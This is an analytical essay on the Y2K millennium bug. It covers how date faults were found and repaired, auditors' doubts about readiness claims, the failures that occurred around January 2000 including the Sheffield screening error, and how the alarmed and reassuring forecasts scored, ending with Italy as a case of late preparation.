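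*Was the Y2K Millennium Bug fear overblown?*, a retrospective in the technology magazine CIO, reports that software usually needed no change or only a simple work-around. But nobody could tell which programs were harmless without checking them, and old systems were often poorly documented.

The owner of a faulty system could repair it, replace it or retire it. Thomas describes how much the remedy varied, even among personal computers. Many only needed their date set by hand once in January 2000. Others ran a 1994–95 version of the Award company's BIOS, the built-in software that starts a PC. If the clock showed a year after 1999, this BIOS reset it to 1994 and no other program could override it, so the owner had to replace the BIOS or the whole machine. The problem extended beyond offices because factories used PCs of this general type to control equipment.

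GAO called testing the most extensive and expensive part of the work, and experts told the committee that it would take between 40 and 70 per cent of the total effort. According to The IT Law Wiki, GAO's November 1998 testing guide described four levels of testing: a single piece of software, several pieces together, the complete system, and a chain of systems from end to end. Dodd noted in June 1998 that officials would say testing took as long as the repairs, yet allow only a few months for it after years of repairs. He expected their timetables to be "blown to smithereens the moment they start testing". Gartner found that 64 per cent of hospitals, mostly small ones, had no plans to test their repairs.

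In the basic test, an engineer set the clock to just before midnight on 31 December 1999, let it run past midnight, and checked that the system still worked and produced correct output. The engineer then had to restart the machine, because quite a few PCs failed only when first started in the new century, resetting their date to one in 1980. A thorough tester repeated the test for 29 February 2000 and for 31 December 2000, the 366th day of the year.

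The system went back into service after testing, which could be difficult when a replacement arrived late. Route Fifty's *Beat the Clock* (1999) relayed GAO's warning that some new systems might not be ready to test until late in 1999, and that agencies might have to run old and new systems side by side, with two sets of data. A repaired system was also not necessarily safe, because the repair could introduce a fault elsewhere in the program.

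The last step was contingency planning. GAO advised agencies to set up a planning project and then carry out a business impact analysis, which would identify the activities they could not suspend and how long they could manage without each system. The next steps were to write the plan and test it. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem noted that GAO wanted the plans to cover failures at business partners and at power and telephone suppliers. This work lagged badly, and in the autumn of 1998 only 13 per cent of the power companies in NERC's survey had contingency plans.

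### Four digits or a window

The thorough repair was date expansion. Programmers changed two-digit years to four digits in every stored record, so that 65 became 1965, and changed the programs to read the longer dates. This permanently removed the ambiguity about the century, but it was slow. A longer date shifts everything that comes after it in a record, so every program that read a file had to change when the file did. One workaround was to keep two copies of a database, with two-digit years for the old programs and four-digit years for the new ones. Another was to store the year as a binary number in the two bytes that had held its two digits. Two bytes can hold more than 65,000 values, enough for any year without lengthening the record.

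Windowing was quicker. The programmer left the two-digit years in the files and added a rule for choosing the century. With a pivot of 30, the rule for a stored year yy is:

full year = 2000 + yy, if yy is between 00 and 29

full year = 1900 + yy, if yy is between 30 and 99

A program with this rule reads 65 as 1965 and 00 as 2000, and correctly calculates the person's age as 35. But a window covers only a hundred years, here 1930 to 2029. The program would read a 1925 birth year as 2025, so a pivot of 30 works better for short loans than for pensioners' records. Windowed programs would also go wrong again once they had to handle dates beyond the window.

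A less obvious weakness appears when two windowed systems exchange records. The committee's own example of windowing used a pivot of 50, which gives different answers from a pivot of 30 for some years:

| Stored year | Pivot of 30 | Pivot of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2025 | 2025 |
| 35 | 1935 | 2035 |
| 65 | 1965 | 1965 |

Suppose a pension fund uses a pivot of 30 and its bank a pivot of 50. In 2000 the fund sends the bank the record of a member born in 1935, who is 65 and due a pension. The bank's program reads the birth year as 2035 and calculates an age of −35. Each system handles the year 2000 correctly and would pass any test its owner ran on it alone. They disagree only about the years from 30 to 49, so even a joint test with a few sample records could miss the fault. Bennett had worried about incompatible repairs in June 1998, and the final report of the Senate Special Committee on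 the Year 2000 Technology Problem still listed mismatched pivots as a possible problem after the rollover.

Some PCs came with a window built in. According to Thomas, their start-up software placed the years 00 to 79 in the 2000s and the rest in the 1900s. This rule is safe for a clock, which only has to show the current date, but it would put most birth dates in the wrong century.

A third method was to shift the years. Days of the week repeat every 28 years within this period, so a system that treats 2000 as 1972 gets the weekdays and the leap day right. Users or another program then have to add the 28 years back.

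### The refinery, the power plant and the biscuit makers

Bennett described the two most alarming test results, both from press reports, at the first hearing of the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem. The committee printed his account without naming either company.

The first case was a fairly modern oil refinery with 90 separate systems that used a microprocessor. The company found detailed documentation for 70 of them. Twelve of the 70 contained date-dependent chips, and four of those 12 failed a Y2K test. Bennett said that any one of the four would have shut the plant down completely or created a hazard that caused other safety systems to shut it down. The company's experts were more worried about the other 20 systems because they did not know what the chips in them did, and they were inclined to replace all 20.

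The four failures were a third of the date-dependent systems but only about 6 per cent of the documented ones. If the 20 undocumented systems failed at the same rate as the documented ones, about one of them was faulty, and the company was ready to replace all 20. That was reasonable if one fault could stop a refinery, but a project run this way could replace far more equipment than would have failed.

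The second story came from U.S. News & World Report of 8 June 1998. A power plant in the Midwest went off-line for a test, and when the clock reached 1 January 2000, a safety system wrongly detected dangerous conditions and shut the generator down. Three days later the engineers repeated the test, and a different part of the plant failed and shut it down again. If the report was accurate, this was strong evidence that a date fault could stop a power plant, which the hearing's opening simulation had assumed. The second shutdown also suggests why testing took so long, because a fault that stops the machine can keep engineers from finding the next one.

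The power industry's own engineers found less dramatic problems. By June 1998, Siebenthal's research institute had collected more than 300 sets of data from utilities and equipment makers. He reported his programme's own findings, which included wrong dates on screens and computers that someone had to restart and set to the new year. However, a failure of the kind U.S. News described would have shown up only in a test of a larger system, and those tests were just starting.

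Kraft, the food company, produced one of the few fault counts based on a large number of devices. The International Y2K Cooperation Center, which Thomas quotes, reported that Kraft tested 832 programmable logic controllers, the small industrial computers that run machinery. About 10 per cent, or 83, used dates, and 4 per cent of those had a date problem. That is three faulty controllers, or roughly 0.4 per cent of the total. Kraft still treated every controller as mission-critical. If one failed on a cooking line and nobody could be sure that the food had been cooked properly, the company would have to destroy the food.

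Assessments of nuclear plants by early 1999 had also found faults in process control, feed water monitoring, refuelling, turbine control and building access control, though the committee gave no totals. The committee thought that these faults should not affect safety but could seriously interrupt electricity production. Older nuclear plants were less exposed because much of their equipment was analogue and did not process dates.

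Most of the figures that large institutions published measured progress. In its first report the committee said that 95 per cent of banks, thrifts and credit unions had satisfactory ratings from their regulators, and that the Social Security Administration had started early and was prepared. Koskinen had testified in June 1998 that Social Security was nearly finished but was still retesting its systems in different configurations. These statements suggest the work was well managed, but they don't include how many faults the programmers found or what those faults would have done. The Pentagon's inspector general counted missing certificates, and NERC measured the percentage of work completed. Working out what would have happened without repairs requires a list of defects, which the committee did not have for most of the economy.

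### From one chip in fifty to one in 100,000

At the June 1998 hearing, Bennett showed the senators a circuit board with nine chips and said every one was at risk. He said estimates of the share of embedded chips that would fail ran from 2 to 5 per cent, and that even 2 per cent of billions of chips could do significant damage. The projected rate was 2 to 3 per cent in late 1998 and early 1999, according to the committee's final report, but only 0.001 per cent in an analysis of testing in the last quarter of 1999. For every billion chips, the forecast had fallen from at least 20 million failures to 10,000. The committee did not say who made the new analysis.

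The low figure makes sense because most chips do not track the date. *Embedded Systems and Y2K* explains that a Y2K failure starts in a real-time clock, which uses a quartz crystal to drive a counter, or in the software that supports the clock. The failure occurs when the system does not recognise a date after 31 December 1999. A chip that times a microwave oven for 30 seconds only counts pulses, so it works without a date.

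The early estimates seem to have mixed up different kinds of embedded system. Thomas cites a British government report that about 5 per cent of embedded systems failed compliance tests, with failure rates of about 15 per cent in factories and 50 to 80 per cent among more sophisticated systems. A system could fail just by printing the wrong year. *Preparing for the Millennium*, a trade article, put the world total at more than 70 billion embedded systems and said that 7 to 8 per cent of systems with embedded chips might fail. Gartner estimated failures separately for simple and complex chips. According to the NZ Herald, it expected fewer than one in 100,000 simple microcontrollers to fail, but expected at least 7 per cent of more complex microprocessors, especially those attached to a clock, to cause temporary problems and 2 per cent to keep malfunctioning.

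So 2 per cent may have been a sensible estimate for processors with clocks that people then applied to every chip in the world. This is an inference, since Bennett did not say where his range came from, but Kraft's results fit it well. The committee wrote that a circuit board could carry 20 to 50 chips. If each of Kraft's controllers had held 20 chips, each with an independent 2 per cent chance of a fault, about a third of the controllers, or some 277, would have been faulty, but Kraft found three.

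The committee presented the revision as something it learned late in 1999, but Marcoccio of Gartner had told it in October 1998 that about one embedded chip in 100,000 would fail, which is the same figure of 0.001 per cent. The committee's first report, four months later, described the faulty percentage only as "relatively small" and warned that millions of chips might need replacing.

The estimated rate of faulty chips fell from 2 per cent to 0.001 per cent mostly because better information corrected an early overestimate. Replacing bad chips must have removed some faults, but it cannot plausibly explain the whole drop. Engineers would have had to find and replace 1,999 of every 2,000 faulty chips, and the committee said that most embedded chips were hard to reach or modify. Marcoccio's testimony also came before much of the repair work.

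Without a mass failure of embedded chips, it is much harder to see how power, water and transport would have stopped together. A sudden national breakdown required a great many machines to stop within a few hours, and embedded systems were the most likely to do so.

Even after the revision, owners had good reason to test their equipment. At Kraft's rate of three in 832, a factory with 100 controllers would have about a 30 per cent chance of having at least one with a date fault, assuming the faults were independent. The committee also pointed out that a manufacturer might put different chips into devices with the same name, model number and year, so owners could not safely judge one device by another. The new figure did not apply to pension, billing and payroll programs, where two-digit years were widespread.

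### Auditors and the word "ready"

For most systems, outsiders had only the owner's word that the repairs were done, and auditors found reasons to doubt it. Senators heard in June 1998 that the Pentagon's inspector general estimated that most of the 430 supposedly ready systems lacked the required certification. Kyl added that, according to GAO, the Agriculture Department had reported systems as compliant when they were still under development.

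Federal agencies reported in May 1998 that only about 40 per cent of their mission-critical systems could handle the date change, according to GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Crisis* (1998). GAO's *Navy Year 2000 Challenges* (1998) compared the Navy's work with the five phases of the assessment guide, which was a better check than asking what percentage of systems were ready. The White House budget office set 31 March 1999 as the deadline for all agencies to be ready. Some missed it, and Nunno recorded that the committee held a hearing about them two weeks later.

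Private companies had the same trouble with their suppliers. Rubright's pipeline company, Sonat, began by asking vendors to certify their equipment, but quickly decided that certificates were not enough and started testing the important devices itself. Thomas saw suppliers refuse to certify equipment that they knew had never contained a clock, so that customers would buy an upgrade.

A report that a system was not ready could therefore also be misleading. GAO found a more innocent example at the Army Corps of Engineers, which runs 75 hydroelectric plants. The Corps reported that plants in four districts would miss the power industry's June 1999 target because their test documentation and contingency plans would be late. It expected to finish the repairs and tests themselves on time.

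GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Crisis* (1999), an April report for the Senate committee, relied on NERC's surveys of utilities to describe the power industry as a whole. Utilities reported having completed an average of 44 per cent of their repairs and testing by November 1998, up from 28 per cent a quarter earlier. Of the companies that generate and transmit power in bulk, 46 per cent expected to miss the June target, and 16 per cent expected to finish only in the last three months of 1999. GAO did not check the answers, because there were too many and it had limited access to the underlying data. About 73 per cent of municipal distributors had not reported their status at all.

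GAO sometimes changed an operator's plans when it could question the operator directly. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, planned to leave the repairs at five fossil-fuel plants, which made up about 26 per cent of its capacity, until their regular maintenance shutdowns in November and December 1999. After GAO raised the risk, the company estimated the cost of rescheduling and moved the shutdowns at three of the plants, including the two largest, to June.

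### Faults that strike together

The cascade argument remained largely untested because engineers could move the clock forward in one power plant, but not in every power plant, telephone exchange and railway at once. The committee acknowledged in February 1999 that nobody had done a comprehensive study of how many utilities would have to fail to endanger an entire grid. Some experts thought a very small percentage might be enough if those utilities were in key locations.

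NERC suggested scenarios for companies to use in contingency planning. In GAO's summary, a probable scenario might include the loss of wired telephone and data links, part of the computer systems that control the grid, and 10 to 15 per cent of generating capacity. A credible worst case was an area-wide blackout caused by a long loss of power plants, control centres and fuel. The scenarios were useful for rehearsals, but they were not forecasts based on the number of faults found in tests.

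Telephone companies came closer to a joint test. The Teleco Forum, an industry group, tested how local telephone networks worked together and found no major problems in the configurations it tried. In early 1999 another group was starting to test long-distance service. The Forum's results were much better evidence than separate certificates, but they covered only one industry and left out the electricity supply that the networks ran on.

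Engineers also learn little about backups from testing single machines. They normally protect a plant against a broken controller by installing a second one. The International Y2K Cooperation Center warned that a spare would not help against a date fault, because it was usually of similar design and would fail in the same way.

A failure of this kind had already occurred at an aluminium plant on 31 December 1996. Its control software subtracted the number of days counted from 366, which gave zero on the last day of a leap year, and the program could not accept zero. The whole system shut down and equipment was damaged. Thomas quotes an account that first places the plant in Western Australia and later in New Zealand. New Zealand fits better, because midnight arrives there two hours before it reaches Tasmania, where a sister plant used the same software. Operators there heard what had happened,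 switched to manual control and avoided the shutdown. Gent had hoped that American utilities would learn from the first failures in the same way, but two power plants in one time zone would have reached midnight at the same time.

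## What failed, and how the forecasts scored

Date faults were disrupting working systems well before 1 January 2000. In its first report, published in February 1999, the Senate committee cited a trade association's estimate that about half of America's major corporations had had some Y2K disruption by March 1998. In surveys before the rollover, over 70 per cent of companies said they had met Y2K glitches. The President's council wrote afterwards that "the public was unaware of virtually all of them". In *The Y2K scare* (2005), the Australian economist John Quiggin quoted this passage and took it to mean that most small firms had repaired things as they broke.

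When a Y2K fault appeared depended on how far ahead the program processed dates. Some British card readers checked dates four days ahead, so they reached 2000 on 28 December 1999. In *Year 2000 Computing Challenge*, GAO's testimony to Congress in January 2000, Joel Willemssen (2000) said the problem affected about 5 per cent of bank-supplied terminals and was largely over by the morning of 30 December. A few federal agencies had minor problems when fiscal year 2000 began in October 1999. According to the State Department's text of Koskinen's November testimony, *Y2K Council Chairman Koskinen on Year-end Preparations* (1999), some of these problems appeared in systems that staff had already fixed and tested.

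### The first weekend

The most serious American failure was at the ground station for one of the Defense Department's intelligence satellite systems. Just after midnight Greenwich time, or 7 p.m. on 31 December in Washington, the department lost the ability to process the system's information. Willemssen reported that backup procedures covered high-priority needs, with activity below the normal peacetime level, until the station returned to full operation on 3 January.

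At the same midnight, eight sites, including Chicago, Atlanta and New York's LaGuardia, lost their warning systems for wind shear, a sudden change of wind that endangers aircraft as they land or take off. Staff restarted the systems, which took five minutes at one site and over two hours at another. The Federal Aviation Administration had no backup for them, so bad weather that evening could have disrupted flights. This was a small example of one fault striking several places at once, as people had feared would happen to the grid. It was easy to fix because staff were on duty and a restart was enough.

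Bennett had worried about incompatible repairs, and staff at the Energy Department's Oak Ridge site found them within a single system. They were testing a system that tracks nuclear material and would normally have been idle over the weekend. One part of its software had begun to put four-digit years in file names, while the part that transferred the files still expected two digits. Staff moved the data on magnetic tape until they had corrected the fault.

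Most of the other confirmed failures involved money and paperwork. A bank that handled payments for Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, could not receive electronic transfers from six contractors. The contractors sent diskettes by overnight mail until the bank fixed its software on 6 January, and at least $50 million reached hospitals and nursing homes a day late. Nearly $700,000 in tax payments also arrived a day late at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, which processed about $5 billion that day.

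The most widespread fault produced more than 470,000 duplicate charges to shoppers. It occurred at over 7,000 small merchants that had not upgraded their card-processing software, although the vendor said it had told them to in February 1999. The card companies refused to settle these merchants' transactions until they upgraded, and over 5,800 had done so by 19 January. These merchants are useful evidence because they had left the fault unrepaired. Other people had to correct the duplicate charges, but the payment system did not collapse, though the banks and card networks the merchants relied on had repaired their own systems.

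Seven American nuclear plants had minor faults in systems that did not affect safety, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem. Two Spanish plants also had trouble with computers that the committee described as non-critical, but Nextgov's *Y2K global glitch list complete* (2000) put the same incidents among the critical failures on an international list. The two accounts can both be correct if the list classified incidents by the importance of the plant rather than of the computer.

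Many faults were minor. About 800 slot machines in Delaware shut down because they read the date as 1 January 1900. Route Fifty's *Agency IT chiefs exhale as systems sail into 2000* (2000) reported that post offices printed receipts with the wrong date. At the end of 3 January, the first business day, Koskinen said that the bug had "been squashed" in the country's key infrastructure.

The leap day caused a second, smaller set of failures. Government Executive's *Y2K leap year causes no major computer glitches* (2000) reported that the Coast Guard had difficulty archiving messages and that some pagers showed the wrong date. Queues grew at Reagan National Airport in Washington because the porters' computer system did not recognise 29 February.

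### The Sheffield screening error

The most serious known result of a Y2K fault came to light in May 2000, almost three months after the committee disbanded. A laboratory at the Northern General Hospital in Sheffield, England, used a program written in 1988 to estimate each pregnant woman's risk of having a child with Down's syndrome. Doctors offered amniocentesis, a more definite test, to women whose estimated risk was above a cut-off, which at most centres was between 1 in 200 and 1 in 300. They did not offer it to everyone because it causes a miscarriage in about 1 in 200 cases.

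Chozos, in *Error handling in NHS screening programmes*, a University of Glasgow thesis, reconstructed the case from the official inquiry's report. The program started with the risk for a woman of the mother's age and adjusted it according to substances in her blood:

final odds = odds from the mother's age × likelihood ratio from the blood test

From 1 January the program got the mother's age wrong, so its estimate of Down's syndrome risk could be badly wrong even when the blood analysis was perfect. Liability Risk and Insurance's *Down's syndrome risks* reported that the laboratory had told one woman, Jane Green, her risk was 1 in 1,320. The corrected figure was 1 in 80, about sixteen times as high and well above the cut-off.

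A senior nurse at another hospital noticed within two weeks that too few high-risk results were coming back. She then found that the laboratory had classed an older woman as low-risk, although any woman over 35 should have counted as high-risk. When she phoned the laboratory, a staff member asked the colleague who had carried out the Y2K tests. The colleague said everything was fine, and nobody logged the complaint. A midwife at a third hospital had the same worry in the spring, phoned several times and finally wrote a letter.

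In May, antenatal staff asked the laboratory to correct two wrong dates of birth. A technician corrected them, but the calculated risks did not change, and the laboratory finally suspected the program. The program's maintainer found and fixed the bug in 37 minutes.

The fault gave about 150 women wrong results, and the number who then had children with Down's syndrome is uncertain, at two or four. Chozos gives 158 women with wrong results, of whom two had children with Down's syndrome and two had late abortions. The Independent's *Millennium bug caused error in Down's screening*, a news story on the inquiry's report, gives 150 out of about 4,000 women tested, with four births and two abortions. An earlier Independent story, *Down's test anguish for 154 women after error*, gives 154. Some of these women might have declined amniocentesis or continued the pregnancy anyway, but the fault took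 away their chance to decide in good time.

Sheffield is a strong argument against relying on "fix on failure" everywhere. The repair took less than an hour, but nobody knew it was needed for nearly five months, because the program kept running and its answers looked plausible. Sheffield is an equally strong argument against trusting a Y2K certificate. The laboratory had tested the program for Y2K faults and passed it, so staff dismissed the first correct warning.

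### The windows that closed in 2020

Programmers who repaired two-digit years with windowing only postponed the problem. If the window ended in 2019, the program would read 20 as 1920. *New Scientist* reported, in a passage that Scoop reprinted, that as many as 80 per cent of the quick fixes of the 1990s used windowing. Programmers chose different end dates, so only some of these fixes expired in 2020.

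A professional wrestling video game, *WWE 2K20*, stopped working at midnight on 1 January 2020, and its developers issued a fix within a day. Slashdot's *This Year's Y2K20 Bug Came Directly From 'A Lazy Fix'* (2020) also described a fault in Splunk, a program that looks for errors in computer systems and that 92 of the 100 largest American companies used. Its makers learned of the fault in November 2019 and released a fix the same week.

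The most famous failure of 2020 may not have been a Y2K fault. Parking meters in New York and dozens of other American cities stopped accepting cards at the start of January. According to CBS New York's *Parking Meters Across NYC Not Accepting Credit Cards* (2020), the city said the software had an end date of 1 January 2020 that the vendor had never updated. In a statement published by the City of New York (2020), the vendor, Flowbird, blamed an anti-fraud setting that disabled card payments. Neither explanation requires a program to mistake 2020 for 1920, and Sophos' *Is the Y2K bug alive after all* (2020) warned that outsiders could not tell whether this was a Y2K-type bug.

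The 2020 failures were mild, even though no worldwide repair campaign preceded them. But they involved only the old code that was still running after 20 years, so they are a poor guide to what unrepaired code would have done in 2000. The Conversation points to two later dates that could cause failures. In 2038, older Unix systems will run out of room to store the number of seconds since 1970, and in 2050, some date windows will end.

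### Date faults and coincidences

The final report of the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem includes a thirteen-page list of incidents. The committee took them from sources it considered reliable but said it could not verify each one or specifically attribute it to Y2K, so the list can't be used to count Y2K failures.

There is good evidence that Y2K caused some of these failures. Engineers traced the duplicate card charges to software that merchants had not upgraded, and the slot machines displayed the wrong century. Only timing links other failures to Y2K, and power lines and telephone exchanges fail in ordinary weeks too. Carson City, Nevada, lost power for half an hour, central Montana lost long-distance calls for about three hours, and railway gates in Shiloh "went down without reason".

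The committee gave no cause for the two most alarming foreign entries on its list: cascading failures of transmission lines in Pakistan and a fault at a Ukrainian nuclear plant that cut power generation by 45 per cent. If date errors had caused them, they would be the closest on the list to the disasters witnesses had described.

Repair work caused some of the damage. In Manatee County, Florida, Y2K fixes produced wrong utility bills, and 20,000 customers received correct ones a month late. The telephone company Ameritech had to reprint part of the Milwaukee directory because software it had updated for Y2K filled the government listings with errors. The emergency call system in Charlotte, North Carolina, broke down during a Y2K test on 29 December. These incidents should be counted against the repair effort, since leaving the software alone would have avoided them. The committee also listed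 a chain of 38 department stores that filed for bankruptcy and partly blamed the price of its new Y2K-ready equipment.

Some reports were false. Willemssen described one that someone had posted on the internet about a hospital dispensing system. The Food and Drug Administration investigated and found nothing wrong.

### What went unreported

Unreported failures probably outnumber false reports. A company that fixed a billing error on Monday morning had no reason to tell its customers or its government. Koskinen guessed on 3 January that some private companies were having glitches and not reporting them.

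Governments also underreported problems. The committee found that 32 countries, including Britain, Canada, Germany and Australia, had reported no incidents on the official international website, although reliable news services had found many. The Deseret News quoted Bennett as saying that people abroad had later denied some problems out of embarrassment. A more innocent explanation is that the website concentrated on problems that reduced a sector's capacity, so Norway could honestly report nothing even though cash registers had failed in its 7-Eleven shops.

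The American reporting centre also had a threshold, to exclude trivial failures. Umpleby (2001) wrote in *Why the Century Date Change Occurred So Smoothly* that he heard at a conference of Y2K managers in late January 2000 that quick repairs had kept most failures below it. Of the failures the managers discussed, 80 per cent were insignificant, 16 per cent caused brief interruptions and 4 per cent caused significant interruptions. Umpleby did not give the total number of failures, so the percentages show only how severe the failures tended to be.

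He also heard that many organisations had switched equipment off for the night and that, by one report, electricity use was a third of normal. Some power equipment failed, but other plants had enough spare capacity that customers noticed nothing. So the night tested the grid less than an ordinary working day would have.

Under-reporting matters most for small faults. It could hide thousands of misdated invoices, but not a regional blackout or a week without banking. Journalists worldwide were looking for such failures, and the managers at Umpleby's conference thought that customers had had fewer problems than usual. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000) similarly concluded that many more glitches had probably occurred than were reported, but that none had seriously disrupted critical services. The exception is a failure like Sheffield's, which does grave harm without interrupting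 anything, and nobody knows how many others like it there were.

### Quiggin's argument from a quiet 1999

Quiggin had not waited for January. He made the sceptical case in two columns for the Australian Financial Review in 1999 and restated it in his 2005 article. Gartner had estimated that 35 per cent of failures would occur during 1999. If the rest came in 2000, then

failures in 2000 = failures in 1999 × 65/35

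or a little under twice as many. Nobody had reported the failure of a critical system in 1999, and twice nothing is nothing. Quiggin concluded that the best estimate for 2000 was zero, "even in the absence of additional remediation".

The argument is clever because it checks the alarmed forecasters' own timetable against events. But the absence of critical failures in 1999 is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose that M independent critical failures were due in all, 35 per cent of them in 1999. The chance of seeing none that year is then about e^(−0.35M), which falls to 5 per cent when M is about 8.6. That would put five or six failures in 2000. A 1999 without critical failures was therefore good evidence against dozens of them, but not against a handful, and a handful could matter if one took down a regional grid.

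Repairs complicate the evidence from 1999. Organisations had good reason to fix first whatever would fail first, so the systems that encountered 2000 dates that year were probably in better condition than those that would encounter them later. Quiggin replied that many organisations, some of them badly prepared, had begun fiscal year 2000 during 1999 without significant trouble. That is a fair answer for accounting systems. But he also wrote that the evidence was "clearly decisive by mid-1999", which seems too early because Gartner expected failures to increase rapidly during 1999 and the federal government's new fiscal year did not start until October.

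The argument is weakest for machines that need only today's date, because a quiet 1999 was no evidence about them. A budgeting program starts using dates in 2000 months early, but a wind-shear alarm or a satellite ground station doesn't use them until midnight on New Year's Eve. Gartner's own chart of expected failures, which the committee reprinted, showed a separate spike for embedded systems at the rollover. Quiggin also argued that changing a battery resets a device's clock, so any device that critically depended on the right date would already have failed. That argument and the low failure rates engineers found in tests together gave a much better reason not to expect a mass failure of embedded systems.

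Most companies had unreported glitches before 2000, so a company that reported none may still have had some. This weakens Quiggin's argument only somewhat, because he was counting critical failures, which are harder to hide, and because glitches that companies fixed before anyone noticed support his case for fix on failure.

The forecast of zero critical failures in 2000 was very nearly right. The satellite ground station was arguably one, and the Sheffield failure did more harm than many failures of systems that organisations had called critical. The forecaster also claimed that there would have been none even without more repairs, but this is as untested as Bennett's claim that the grid would certainly have failed.

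### Scoring the forecasts

A forecast can be scored only if events in January 2000 could have contradicted it, which rules out some of the best-known warnings. In *Year 2000 Recession?*, the economist Edward Yardeni (1998) phrased his prediction as a question and added the motto "Prepare for the worst. Hope for the best." Koskinen said after the rollover that "the world as we knew it would end" if nobody had done more than they had by early 1998, but people did do more, so his claim can't be tested.

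| Forecast | What happened | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Bennett, June 1998: the grid would certainly fail if the date changed that weekend | Utilities had 18 more months for repairs | Conditional on inaction, untested |
| Marcoccia, June 1998: the utilities' delays "will cause major disruptions" at home and overseas | No major disruptions | Wrong |
| Gartner, October 1998: American power and telephone trouble would be isolated and minor | Minor, local faults | Right |
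| Gartner, October 1998: the worst-prepared countries would have widespread, moderate power cuts | Scattered reports of outages, few with a known cause | Wrong |
| Gartner, October 1998: 15 per cent of American companies would have at least one mission-critical failure | Nobody made a comparable count | Too vague to score |
| Projections of late 1998 and early 1999: 2 to 3 per cent of embedded chips would fail | Tests in late 1999 pointed to 0.001 per cent, and few failed | Wrong |
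| Gershwin of the CIA, 1999: "significant" failures were likely in Russia, Ukraine, China and Indonesia | Local faults, such as a pump failure that left 8,900 Russians without heat | Too vague to score |
| Koskinen, November 1999: power, telephone, financial and transport networks "will make a successful transition" | They did | Right |

The table omits Bennett's other figure, a 40 per cent chance that the grid would fail, because one uneventful night cannot refute it. Squaring the gap between the forecast and the outcome still gives it a score, where lower is better. If "fail" meant a large blackout, 40 per cent scores 0.16, which is better than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50 per cent and much worse than the 0.0025 for a forecast of 5 per cent.

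The reassuring forecasts did well, particularly the late ones. Nunno recorded an assessment of 30 March 1999 in which the federal telephone regulator was "guardedly optimistic" that disruptions would be minimal. CBS News' *Clinton Y2K Concerns* reported that the president expected "no major national breakdowns". Both forecasts were right, but by then officials knew much more about the repairs than anyone had in June 1998. The forecasts would also have been right if the danger had never existed, so their success does not help decide between the two explanations for why so little went wrong.

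The accuracy of Gartner's 15 per cent forecast depends on what counts as a failure. If any Y2K glitch counts, the forecast was far too low, because over 70 per cent of companies had reported one before 2000 began. But Marcoccio meant a failure that would cost at least $20,000 to recover from. The President's council counted over 23 million small businesses in the United States. If 15 per cent of them had each lost $20,000, the losses would have totalled $69 billion. Many of those firms were tiny and had little that could fail, but losses of even a tenth of that sum would have been hard to miss.

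These readings allow almost any score. The following figures assume, for illustration only, that 70 per cent of companies had glitches and that the percentages from Umpleby's conference applied to each glitch independently. If each of those companies had one glitch, 14 per cent of all companies would have had at least a brief interruption, almost exactly Gartner's figure, but under 3 per cent would have had a significant one. If each had five, the shares would rise to 47 and 13 per cent.

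France comes closest to allowing a direct check of the forecasts. Gartner had put it in a group of countries where it expected 33 per cent of companies to have a mission-critical failure. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem listed malfunctions in finance, personnel and production systems at more than 15 per cent of French small businesses, a figure it had not verified. Even if all of these malfunctions were mission-critical, Gartner's forecast for France was probably about twice the actual rate.

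## Countries and firms that prepared less

Italy, Russia, South Korea and a great many small firms seemed to have done little about Y2K, yet none of them suffered the breakdowns that witnesses had described. This is better evidence for the sceptics than the quiet New Year in the United States, which is weak evidence because Americans had spent about $100 billion to prevent breakdowns. *Were the Y2K Preparations in Vain?*, an article from early 2000, reported that sceptics were citing Italy and Paraguay as countries that had spent little and fared as well as the United States.

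This comparison is a natural experiment, set up by circumstances rather than by a researcher. It is the closest anyone can get to seeing what would have happened if the United States had not repaired its computers, but it has two weaknesses. Countries did not skip the repairs at random, since those that relied least on computers had the least reason to make them. Commentators have also often asserted that a country "did little" without any data on what its companies did.

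### What a quiet day shows in different places

Bayes' rule shows why Italy matters more than the United States. The numbers here are invented. Suppose the Y2K danger was either serious, with an 80 per cent chance of disaster in a country that did no work, or slight, with a 2 per cent chance, and that each was equally likely beforehand. After a quiet New Year, the probability that the danger was serious is

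P(serious | quiet) = P(quiet | serious) / [P(quiet | serious) + P(quiet | slight)]

Suppose also that thorough preparation removes 95 per cent of the risk. In a well-prepared country, the chance of disaster is 4 per cent if the danger was serious and 0.1 per cent if it was slight. A quiet day is almost certain either way, so seeing one lowers the probability that the danger was serious only from 50 to 49 per cent.

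| Country | Chance of a quiet day if the danger was serious | Chance if it was slight | Belief in "serious" after a quiet day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well prepared | 96% | 99.9% | 49% |
| No protection at all | 20% | 98% | 17% |
| No work of its own, but spillover removes 70% of the risk | 76% | 99.4% | 43% |

Spillover, in the last row, is the main difficulty for the sceptics. It is the protection that one country or organisation gains from work done by others, as when an American company sells a corrected program in Milan. With enough spillover, we can learn little more from a country that did nothing than from one that did everything.

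Sceptics can answer that there was more than one such country. Ten quiet countries are stronger evidence against a serious danger than one, but much weaker evidence than ten independent trials, because the same corrected software could have protected all ten. If their outcomes had been independent, and each country had this much spillover, ten quiet days would have reduced belief in a serious danger to about 6 per cent.

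The argument therefore depends on how little these countries really did, and on how much protection they got from elsewhere.

### Italy: a late government and earlier companies

Italy is Quiggin's main example. Its official Y2K body first met in February 1999. The body's head, Enrico Bettinelli, estimated that only 15 per cent of Italians knew what the millennium bug was and that 20 per cent thought it was a serious problem.

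The body had existed on paper since August 1998, according to *Linee guida per affrontare e risolvere il problema del cambiamento di data* (1999), guidelines from the Italian energy regulator, the Autorità per l'energia elettrica e il gas. In late February 1999 the government asked parliament for 5 billion lire, roughly $3 million, to pay for the body's work. The bill, Senato della Repubblica's *Disposizioni urgenti per l'adeguamento dei sistemi informatici e computerizzati al passaggio all'anno* (1999), includes 1 billion lire for monitoring, 700 million for publicity and 700 million for staff overtime, but nothing for repairing computers. Another group of senators proposed a tax credit worth half of what a business spent on Y2K work, at a cost of 350 billion lire over two years. According to the Senato della Repubblica, the Senate committee that examined both bills left out the credit and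 did not send its text to the full chamber until 28 April.

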